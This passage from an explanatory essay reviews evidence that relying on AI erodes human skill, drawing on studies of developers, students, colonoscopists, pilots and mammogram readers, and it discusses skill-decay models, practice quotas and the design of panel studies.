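| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
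| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The developers who used AI without much loss of learning all asked it to explain things. Those who had it fix their code took the longest and learned the least, so time saved doesn't explain how much people learned. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the two developers who scored 86% might have done as well without AI.

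Early trials of the experiment also show how hard it is to test people without AI. In the first, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings before they trusted the results. Researchers who test unaided performance with an online quiz should expect the same problem.

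### Hints instead of answers

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial with high-school students who practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Park and colleagues report that students who practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. A third group used a version that gave hints and withheld answers. Park and colleagues say this version eliminated the decline, while Liu and colleagues say it only reduced it. By both accounts, it did much less harm than the unrestricted version.

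The sessions had a fixed length, so students with GPT-4 presumably spent as much time on maths as everyone else, but they lost practice in working out the answers.

The effects can last beyond a session. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse later.

Two other studies, which Shen and Tamkin summarise, found that gains made with AI did not last once people stopped using it. In one, by Wu and colleagues, AI improved people's writing on tasks such as a welcome email, but they did no better on the next task, which they did without AI. In the other, Wiles and colleagues found that consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after they lost access. These people failed to keep an improvement, which is different from losing a skill they already had. A company that lets its analysts do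 data science with AI may accept this, as long as it doesn't later need them to check the AI's statistics.

Developers often say that AI teaches them things. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. Of these, 36.9% described doing work that had previously been beyond them, and some described learning new skills. But the survey didn't test what they could do without AI, and the consultants in Wiles and colleagues' study might also have said they were learning while they still had AI.

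### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence about experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if the doctor doesn't remove them. Software can watch the video and mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

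Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared procedures done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 unaided procedures afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

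Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided procedures before and after the AI software arrived. This comparison was not randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, but its randomisation applied only after the software arrived, when the date of each procedure decided whether the doctor had AI.

The workload also increased. By the study's counts, the same doctors did 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 648 without AI and 734 with it. The second count excludes the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, so the increase was at least 74%. Doctors who do that many more procedures in about the same time may simply look less carefully.

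The patients in the second period were also slightly younger (a median of 59, compared with 62), which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They had less information about other differences, and didn't know, for example, why 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones had come in.

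Margondai and colleagues summarise two further objections from other researchers. The first is that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, so readers can't tell whether the doctors were rushing. The second is that two other measures did not fall significantly, which the critics find hard to reconcile with a loss of skill.

The second objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same one-fifth drop as in the detection rate. The drop was not statistically significant because the number varies so much between patients. But the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. If the doctors got worse, they seem to have missed mostly the less dangerous growths.

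### Lost practice or a new habit

Even if AI did cause the drop, lost practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still did almost half of their procedures without AI, and the number of unaided procedures fell by only 18%, from 795 to 648. A doctor with 27 years' experience probably wouldn't lose much skill at finding polyps after three months of this reduction.

A change of habit is a better explanation. In a published letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) point to an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the screen when they had AI. They argue that doctors start waiting for the software to mark something instead of searching the whole image. If doctors carry this habit into days without the software, they will miss more. The habit could start within weeks, and it might also disappear quickly once doctors notice it.

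van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter, suggest that doctors may redirect their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They don't consider this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. In reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

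Their reply also raises a problem for trials of the software. In pooled results from 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, yet many observational studies found no benefit. In a trial, the same doctors may work with AI one day and without it the next. If using AI makes them worse on the days without it, the comparison will exaggerate the benefit. A drop as large as the Polish one would account for about three quarters of the 8.1 points.

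### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Their measure was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

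| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

This contradicts the Polish study less clearly than it first appears to. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. That would lower their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI also didn't help these doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. The study measured only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it may have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

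Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any decline might therefore be temporary. A temporary decline would also fit a habit better than a lost skill, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that this explanation remains a guess. Mori worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain their different results.

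The other study, a three-year one by Okumura and colleagues, is the best field evidence here of people keeping their skills while using AI. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not fall after the software arrived, and that the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But doctors can also improve over three years through ordinary experience, which could hide some harm from AI.

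None of these studies shows that doctors who lost more practice declined more. Researchers could test this by comparing each doctor's number of unaided procedures with the change in that doctor's detection rate. With 13 or 19 doctors, though, they would probably see only a very strong relationship.

### Pilots and recent flying

Aviation studies have measured practice more directly. Gan and Gan describe two that tested airline pilots in simulators. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots' handling of the aircraft was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected pilots fly a precision approach to landing by hand. Recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

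The argument about AI and practice depends on this relationship, and it is encouraging that researchers found it in a random sample. But nobody assigned the pilots a set amount of hand flying. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may enjoy it and choose to do it more often, in which case skill would be causing practice.

These results also complicate Casner and colleagues' (2014) finding that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact, because recent practice shouldn't matter much if automation doesn't erode those skills. Both findings probably hold, since a pilot's manual skills can decline a little and still be good enough to land the plane. Thinking skills declined more. Park and colleagues report that 38% to 44% of pilots in this line of research failed basic tests of keeping track of the situation.

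A meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998) found a similar pattern across many kinds of skill. According to Gan and Gan, people who stop using a skill lose it faster if the task is mental or depends on accuracy than if it is physical. Code review is mental and depends on accuracy, but the meta-analysis concerns people who stopped using a skill altogether. The payments engineer's case depends on whether reading the agent's code maintains the skill that writing and debugging used to maintain.

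### How fast a skill fades

Park and colleagues try to estimate the rate of loss. Their equation for a person's skill is:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

*H* is skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of the work the person hands over. The first half of the equation is learning, which happens at rate α on the work people still do themselves. The small constant ε lets someone with almost no skill start learning. The second half is forgetting, at rate β. If someone hands over everything, *D* is 1, the learning half vanishes, and skill decays exponentially:

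H(t) = H(0) × e^(−βt)

Park and colleagues chose β to match one result from each of four fields. The last column follows from the exponential formula:

| Field | Loss they assumed | Fitted β | Time to lose half the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 17% after 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
| Colonoscopy | 21% after 12 weeks | 0.02 per week | 8 months |
| Navigation | 30% after 36 months | 0.01 per month | 6 years |
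| Flying | 38% after about 240 months | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

The reported difference of about 25 times between the rates of skill loss compares a rate per session with a rate per month. When both are expressed per month, the rate for colonoscopy is about 43 times the rate for flying. With rates this far apart, an engineer could estimate that her debugging skill would last anywhere from a few months to a whole career.

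Most of these figures don't measure forgetting. The students with GPT-4 scored 17% below other students, but those other students had learned more in the meantime, so the GPT-4 group may have forgotten nothing. The navigation figure is inferred from a correlation. The flying figure is the share of pilots who failed a task. Park and colleagues treat it as a 38% fall in ability, assuming that nearly all of the pilots could have passed before.

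The remaining evidence comes from colonoscopy, where detection was measured before and after AI was introduced. Even if AI caused the whole drop, the confidence interval allows a β from 0.005 to 0.038 per week. Doctors who stopped working unaided for a year would keep 78% of their skill at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. The Norwegian results are compatible with no loss.

The fit also sets the share of procedures that the Polish doctors handed over to AI at 100%, but they used AI in only 53%. Using 53% instead nearly doubles the estimate of β, to about 0.038 (0.02 ÷ 0.53).

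One measurement can't show the shape of the decline either. Skill could end up 21% lower after 12 weeks by falling steadily, which would be alarming, or by dropping in the first fortnight and then staying level, which might be tolerable. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data left over to test each fit, but argue that their equation is valuable because it describes four different fields. However, an equation with an adjustable rate can match any single decline, so fitting all four is weak support for it.

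A second test uses more data, fitting the equation to maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It uses the spread of internet access as a proxy for the share of thinking that students hand over. This gives a more precise rate, but the rate can wrongly include the effects of anything else that changed in schools over those two decades.

The model's most worrying prediction is that people who lose nearly all of a skill can hardly get it back, which follows from its assumption that learning depends on the skill a person already has. Park and colleagues cite the students with the guided tutor as early support, saying that they kept practising and recovered fully. But they also report that those students never declined, so there was no recovery to observe.

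Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) build a similar model in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, but are more careful about the evidence. They say that existing studies do not establish a lasting decline after people stop using AI, and they treat irreversible decline as a hypothesis. That is a fair reading. To estimate β with any confidence, researchers would need to test the same people at least three or four times during a period without practice.

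### Skills that never form

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment started with no knowledge of Trio, so they had none to lose. At the payments company, the person most at risk would be a new graduate, not the engineer.

A company could easily overlook a decline in unaided judgement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the data companies collect on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have. Output can look excellent as long as the people checking it learned their trade before AI arrived. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper leaves open whether AI is already eroding learning widely.

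Colonoscopy research has the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helps less experienced doctors detect more adenomas. It names their later performance without AI as the priority for future research. Results from the inexperienced doctors in Norway partly answer this question, since they detected about as much after using AI as before. But they had gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last periods, and the study had no comparison group of similar doctors who went without AI. Without it, they might have reached a plateau anyway or improved more.

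*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses field data to compare groups of people who began training at different times, and finds that the newer groups practise in a style consistent with AI help. Established users switching to AI don't explain the difference. We would expect this pattern if AI mainly affected people who are still learning, although the paper says its field data do not show that AI caused the change.

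A survey of developers suggests what newcomers might be missing. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that when they use AI, they less often step through code with a debugger, talk problems through with colleagues, review other people's changes or get feedback on their own changes. They also said they more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems on their own, about as often as before.

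That may be enough practice for the engineer, because she already knows how to follow a payment through the code line by line. The graduate could fix just as many bugs with the agent's help and rarely have to do this himself. Researchers can measure what she has lost by comparing her with her own earlier results, but to measure what he has missed, they have to compare him with graduates who learned without AI.

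## How much practice people need to check AI work

Suppose the payments engineer used to catch 16 of 20 planted faults without AI and now catches 14. Whether this decline matters depends on how many she needs to catch. She still has skill to spare if her company needs her to catch only 12, but if it needs 18, she wasn't good enough even before she started using the agent.

Gan and Gan offer a way to set such a requirement. They define "verification capacity" as the ability to detect a particular kind of error without the usual automated checker, and they ask how much of it an organisation needs to have when the checker stops working. At the payments company, the checker is the second AI that passes or rejects the agent's changes. The agent might keep producing code after the checker goes offline, or after the company starts taking a new kind of payment that the checker handles badly.

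### Turning a target into a requirement

The company first chooses the error, such as charging a customer twice. It then decides what share of these errors reviewers must catch unaided and what share of sound changes they may wrongly flag. It needs a limit on false alarms because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. If the failed checker provides no information at all, the requirement is:

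required capacity = [z(share to catch) + z(1 − share wrongly flagged)]² − d′² of untrained people

The sum in square brackets is the d′ reviewers need to tell faulty changes from sound ones. Subtracting the squared d′ of people without specialist training leaves the part that must come from expertise.

In Gan and Gan's illustration, untrained people have a squared d′ of 0.25. If reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag 5% of correct changes, they need a capacity of 2.46 to catch half of the errors and 8.31 to catch 90%. If they are allowed to wrongly flag 20%, they need only 4.26 to catch 90% of the errors. A company could therefore manage with less skilled reviewers during an outage if it accepted more delays from wrongly flagged changes.

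Capacity then changes over time:

future capacity = current capacity that survives + practice and training that have taken effect

Simulations and exercises count as practice, even if they differ from the work people used to do, as long as later tests show that people have learned from them.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays for practice and training and also bears the full cost of every error it misses. In each period it chooses whatever keeps its total expected costs lowest. They compare three checkers, each of which fails after a long time in working order:

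| Quality of checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human capacity | Errors caught while checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are outputs of a model, not measured failure rates. With the strongest checker, the organisation catches almost everything until the checker fails. Its reviewers then do little better than untrained people, who would catch 12.6%. The organisation starts rebuilding its reviewers' skills at once, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

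The organisation lets skill decline because skill adds little when the checker is good. Under the model's formula, the first unit of human capacity raises detection by about 11 percentage points alongside the weakest checker, but by only a quarter of a point alongside the strongest. The same unit would add about 17 points during a checker failure, but a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period, so the organisation mostly stops providing practice.

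The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because a better checker reduces errors overall. Over a long run that includes failures, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. This trade-off might be sensible if the errors are double charges that the company can refund, but not if one bad change could bring down the whole payment system.

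Avoiding the trade adds fairly little to total cost in the model. If the organisation with the strongest checker must always have reviewers who can catch at least half of the errors unaided, its total cost, including the harm from missed errors, rises by about 15%, from 0.70 to 0.81 per period. A company could buy the better checker, fund the extra practice and still be much better off than with the weakest checker, where the cost would be 1.84.

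An organisation that bears only part of the harm from its errors has less reason to pay. When Gan and Gan assume that an organisation with the middle checker bears 30% of that harm, its reviewers catch 23% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 50%.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that people and the checker supply separate evidence that can be added together. If both rely on the same mistaken specification, neither will catch the error. Some tools also make expertise more valuable, for example by producing a warning that only an experienced engineer can interpret. A company with such a tool would have more reason to keep its reviewers in practice, which could reverse the result.

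The result also depends on people contributing something even when the checker is working properly. If they mattered only when it failed, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. The model leaves out automation bias, so a company whose reviewers defer to the checker would get less from their skill than the model predicts.

Gan and Gan chose their numbers for illustration. In their model, people lose 15% of their capacity each period, and the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, in spells averaging about eight periods. A period has no fixed length, so the 15% could be lost over a week or a year. An AI service that was down a fifth of the time would probably lose its customers, but a checker could easily be unreliable for that long on an unfamiliar kind of payment. The direction of the result is plausible, but the 21.5% is not reliable as a forecast.

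### Retraining takes time

If a company retrains its reviewers only after the checker fails, the training will come too late to help with that day's decisions.

Suppose the company needs a capacity of 1, people lose 10% of what they have in each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. The reviewers must handle the decision at the moment of failure and the next three without it. If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73. To have 1 left at the last of these decisions, they must start with:

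1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

Gan and Gan use this example, and the table below repeats it with a slower and a faster rate of loss. The last column translates the result into detection for a company that wants its reviewers to catch 90% of errors throughout, with 5% false alarms:

| Capacity lost each period | Left at the fourth decision after starting at 1 | Starting capacity needed | Errors reviewers must catch on the first day |
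|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.94 | 1.06 | 91% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 1.37 | 96% |
| 25% | 0.42 | 2.37 | 99.8% |

The company hardly needs a reserve at the slow rate, but at the fast rate its reviewers would have to be almost perfect on the first day, which isn't realistic. A longer wait makes this difference much larger. If training took 12 periods to help, the starting capacity would be 1.25 at the slow rate, 3.19 at the middle rate and almost 24 at the fast rate.

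Nobody seems to have measured the rate for code review, and rates fitted to other skills vary widely, so a company can't yet know which row of the table applies to it.

The payments company may not need to rely on its reviewers' memory, though. Trainees partway through a course will add capacity during the wait, and checking changes by hand may keep skills up. The company could also use a second checker, bring in outside experts or stop releasing code. Gan and Gan point out that the human reserve can be zero if an organisation can safely delay its decisions. Postponing new features for a week is probably cheaper for the company than keeping every reviewer fully practised all year, but it can't postpone an urgent security fix.

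### Quotas for reactor operators and pilots

Some regulators require a minimum amount of recent practice, without calculating how much skill people need to keep. US federal regulations (eCFR, *Licenses*) require operators at nuclear power plants to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming normal duties.

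An operator could meet this quota with seven shifts in which nothing went wrong, and so get no practice at the diagnosis that Bainbridge worried about. Other parts of the same regulations address this by requiring operators to pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years. Operators must also rehearse certain failures, such as a loss of coolant, every year, and may do so in a simulator.

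The United States also has newer rules that set no fixed number of shifts. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that the nuclear regulator unveiled them in March as a licensing framework for any type of reactor. eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires each plant to have an approved programme in which operators do the job "as needed to maintain proficiency". The amount of practice can therefore suit the plant, but its owner has to work out how much is enough.

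The quota for airline pilots is smaller. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and pilots may do them in an approved simulator. The rule doesn't require them to fly by hand. A pilot who misses the quota has to do three takeoffs and landings under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

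### An audit of hand flying

A regulator who counts landings learns little about how much pilots fly by hand. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. An audit by the US transport department's Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), found that the FAA had not checked whether hand flying had increased, and was "not well positioned" to determine how often pilots did it.

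FAA officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two had analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of those told pilots to hand fly only in "low-threat" environments, but acknowledged that they rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

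The FAA's tests did not fill the gap, because they required pilots to demonstrate manoeuvres such as landings but allowed varying levels of automation. A pilot who carried out these tests told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making a mistake while being graded.

Asking pilots how much they practised would not have been enough either. The audit cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On manoeuvres using only basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 that the FAA's standard required. The pilots may have exaggerated how much they flew by hand, or their usual hand flying may have been easier because other instruments guided them. Similarly, an engineer could report debugging regularly but find it easier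 because an AI agent suggests where to look.

The FAA replied that a 2013 rule had already added manual manoeuvres to pilots' training. The auditors weren't satisfied, because the FAA hadn't shown that the additions were enough.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, but advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. This is reasonable, since a quota without evidence could give false reassurance. But without a quota, pilots and airlines have no minimum to meet, and the busiest will probably practise least. The guidance also warns that pilots know many of the required hand-flown exercises so well that these may not measure their underlying skill, and it recommends adding unexpected ones.

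### What more mammograms buy

Breast screening is a better test of whether a quota tracks skill, because programmes record both how many mammograms each person reads and how well they do. The quotas vary about tenfold. US federal regulations (eCFR) require doctors to have read at least 960 mammograms in 24 months, or 480 a year. Most Canadian provinces use a benchmark of 1,000 a year, according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*, while England has required 5,000.

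The English figure originally came from expert opinion. Cheung, Press and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes*, compared it with the records of 759 people who read mammograms from 6.1 million women between 2014 and 2017:

| Mammograms read per year | Women recalled for more tests | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
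| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

People who read more mammograms found about the same number of cancers with fewer false alarms. For every 1,000 women screened, someone reading 10,000 mammograms a year recalled about 13 fewer than someone reading 2,000. This difference in skill spares women needless worry and tests, but raising the reading quota probably wouldn't catch more cancers.

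Missed cancers are harder to count. Two readers checked each mammogram, and the busiest first readers less often missed a cancer that the second reader caught. Cheung and colleagues warn that this could reflect who worked with whom and how clinics settled disagreements. They also could not link cancers that appeared later to the readers who had missed them.

The comparison also doesn't show that reading more mammograms improved anyone's performance, because clinics may give more work to people who raise fewer false alarms. 42% of the readers read fewer than the 5,000 mammograms the programme required, and the results show no sudden improvement at that threshold.

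More practice isn't always better. A Norwegian study that Cheung and colleagues cite suggested that the best volume is between 4,000 and 10,000 cases a year, and that cancer detection tended to fall above that range.

### Counting practice or testing skill

Regulators sometimes count how much people practice because they have no good test of competence. When the US government proposed its experience rules for mammography in Federal Register (1996), it acknowledged that no test of continuing competence existed. Counting also takes few resources, and it is better than nothing if recent practice predicts performance, as was the case among airline pilots in simulators.

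But case counts become a less informative measure of practice as AI takes over more of the work. A radiologist could read 5,000 mammograms in a year with every suspicious spot already marked by software, and a programmer could approve 5,000 code changes without reading any of them properly. A useful quota would count only unaided work and require some of it to be difficult.

Software companies can test skill directly with planted faults. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people must catch, not on hours. The engineer might need two hours of unaided debugging a month to keep catching that many errors, while a colleague might need ten.

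Test results should take priority over hours of practice, because an engineer who passes comfortably after little practice doesn't need more of it. The company would still have to test her often enough to notice a decline before she fell below the target. Each test would also need new faults, or she would learn the test, as pilots learn their standard exercises.

### What European law asks of overseers

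Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems used in hiring and medicine, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret outputs, and override or reverse what the system does.

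Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for many systems, so they may not yet apply to a particular company.

According to Gan and Gan, the Act does not specify how people maintain their competence once AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that competence for periods when an automated part of the system is unavailable. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance rules in general for describing what overseers must do but including little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

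A hospital could appoint a radiologist with 20 years' experience to oversee an AI system that reads scans. She would clearly be competent on her first day, but if the system then did nearly all the reading, she might be much less competent five years later. These duties set no deadline for the hospital to check whether she was.

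## How to design a panel that follows the same people

To tell whether a radiologist has lost skill after five years with AI, a hospital needs to know how well she read scans at the start and how much reading she did in between. A study of AI and lost practice needs the same information about hundreds of people, so it must be a panel, a study that measures the same people repeatedly, in rounds called waves. Most figures on AI use come instead from repeated cross-sections, surveys that ask the same questions of different people each time.

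### Why one diary day per person hides change

Suppose 100 engineers each average 60 minutes of debugging a day. Their company buys an AI agent, and a year later half of them average 30 minutes and the other half 90. A repeated cross-section with one diary day per person would show an average of 60 minutes both times. The answers would vary a little more in the second year, but they already varied in the first because an engineer may debug for three hours on Monday and not at all on Tuesday.

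Frazis and Stewart explain in *How to Think About Time-Use Data* that researchers usually want to know about people, but time diaries sample person-days. A cross-section also can't link changes in a person's practice to changes in their skill. If average debugging time and average test scores both fall, the engineers who spend less time debugging may not be the ones whose scores fell.

Going back to the same people helps only if each of them fills in more than one day per wave. If an engineer's debugging time varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 80 minutes, the difference between one day this year and one day next year has a standard deviation of about 113 minutes (80 × √2), even if her habits haven't changed. Measuring her own change with a standard error of ten minutes would take 128 diary days in each wave. A panel can therefore use diaries to measure a group's average change,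 but it needs usage logs, which run every day, to measure one engineer's change with much precision.

### Whom to follow, and on which task

A panel of ordinary adults would contain too few people who do any one judgement task. If one adult in a hundred reviews code, a panel of 10,000 has about 100 reviewers, and they would work on systems too different for one test to suit them all. Researchers would do better to recruit through companies that are about to give their engineers a new AI tool. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), which proposes a method for testing what people retain after using AI, similarly recommends testing professional tools on the professionals who will use them.

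Researchers should recruit both experienced engineers and new graduates, and analyse the two groups separately. They also need some graduates who are learning the same job without the tool, to compare with the rest.

The task should come up often and have answers that someone can check. Gan and Gan suggest a recurring task in which independent experts can settle who was right, or in which researchers can plant errors. Code review and reading scans both qualify. Loan approval is harder to study, because a bad loan may take years to default and a good one can default through bad luck.

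Researchers should also keep following people who change teams or leave the company, because these moves may be effects of the assistant. For example, an engineer might move into management because she no longer enjoys reviewing an agent's code.

### How many people and how many diary days

Suppose researchers want to detect an average change of ten minutes a day in debugging time between two waves. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Every number in this example is an assumption, including the day-to-day standard deviation of 80 minutes, which a pilot study would have to replace. If everyone changes by the same amount and nobody drops out, the formula is:

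people needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 80² ÷ (*k* × 10²)

Here *k* is the number of diary days per person in each wave. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The factor of 2 accounts for day-to-day noise in both waves. The study needs about 1,000 people with one diary day per wave, or about 250 with four.

Both versions collect about 2,000 diary days, but asking each person for more days avoids the cost of recruiting 750 more people, testing their skills and collecting their logs. That cost is probably much higher than the cost of the diaries. *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (McKenzie, 2012) makes the general case for measuring noisy outcomes several times, using examples such as business profits and household spending.

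The four days should be spread over several weeks. The formula assumes that a person's activities on Monday don't help predict those on Tuesday, but an engineer fixing an outage will debug all week. If each person's days within one week had a correlation of 0.2, four days from that week would provide as much information as 2.5 independent days, and the study would need 400 people instead of 250.

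A real study would also have to relax the formula's other assumptions:

| Added assumption | One diary day per wave | Four diary days per wave |
|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day variation only | 1,000 | 250 |
| People's true changes differ, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes | 1,100 | 320 |
| A comparison group of equal size | 4,300 | 1,300 |
| Teams of ten, whose members' measured changes correlate at 0.05 | 6,200 | 1,900 |
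| One person in five drops out | 7,800 | 2,300 |

Each row includes the assumptions above it, and the last three rows give the total for both groups.

A comparison group increases the required sample size more than any other addition to the panel. Without one, researchers can't tell whether engineers debugged less because of the agent or because the company had a quiet year. But subtracting one group's change from the other's doubles the variance, so each group has to be twice as large as a single-group panel, which makes the total sample four times as large.

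Researchers who assign the groups at random can reduce the number of people they need by adjusting for each person's first measurement in a regression instead of subtracting it from the last. The reduction is large when the outcome varies a lot from one measurement to the next, according to the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, McKenzie's summary of the published paper. If engineers' usual debugging times had a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and everyone in a group changed by the same amount, the adjustment would cut the number of engineers needed by about 32% with one diary day per wave and 15% with four. The adjustment is riskier when people choose their own group, because adjusting for a noisy first measurement removes only part of the difference that already existed between the groups.

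Aiming to detect a larger change reduces the required sample much more. A study designed to detect a change of 20 minutes a day needs a quarter as many people, or fewer than 600 with four diary days. An engineer who used to debug for an hour a day and now debugs for 40 minutes has lost a third of that practice, so 20 minutes is a reasonable target for people who rely heavily on an agent. A study with that target would miss a smaller loss spread over everyone.

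Detecting an average change is also easier than showing that the people who lost the most practice lost the most skill. If the true correlation between the two losses were 0.5, then under the assumptions in the table's second row, researchers would see a correlation of about 0.13 with one diary day per wave and 0.23 with four, even if they measured skill perfectly. This is the main reason to link logs for as many participants as will agree, although many refuse.

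### Waves and logs

Two waves of measurement can show that skill fell, but not whether it is still falling. Five waves, six months apart, would cover two years and give researchers some idea of how the decline changes over time. At least one wave has to take place before the engineers get the tool. Two would be better, because they would identify engineers who were already debugging less each year.

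In each wave, participants would keep a diary for four days, with extra columns for who drafted the work and who judged it, and take an unaided test. Between waves, the company's software would record every code change, who or what wrote it, how long the reviewer had it open, and whether they approved it. The agent's logs would add the prompts.

Researchers could also use the logs to check whether the diary days were typical. For example, six months of review records would show whether the engineer's four diary days fell during a rewrite of the payment system.

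### Repeating the unaided test

The unaided test removes the agent and the AI checker, but researchers have to decide what else people may use. An engineer who had a debugger and web search in the first wave and neither in the last would score worse even if she had lost no skill. Trattner recommends stating in advance what is allowed and keeping it the same across waves.

Each wave also needs faults that participants haven't seen before, and the new ones may be harder. Trattner points out that a difference in scores between two uncalibrated sets of questions doesn't measure learning or skill loss. One solution is to write five sets of faults and give them to each person in a random order, so that every set appears in every wave.

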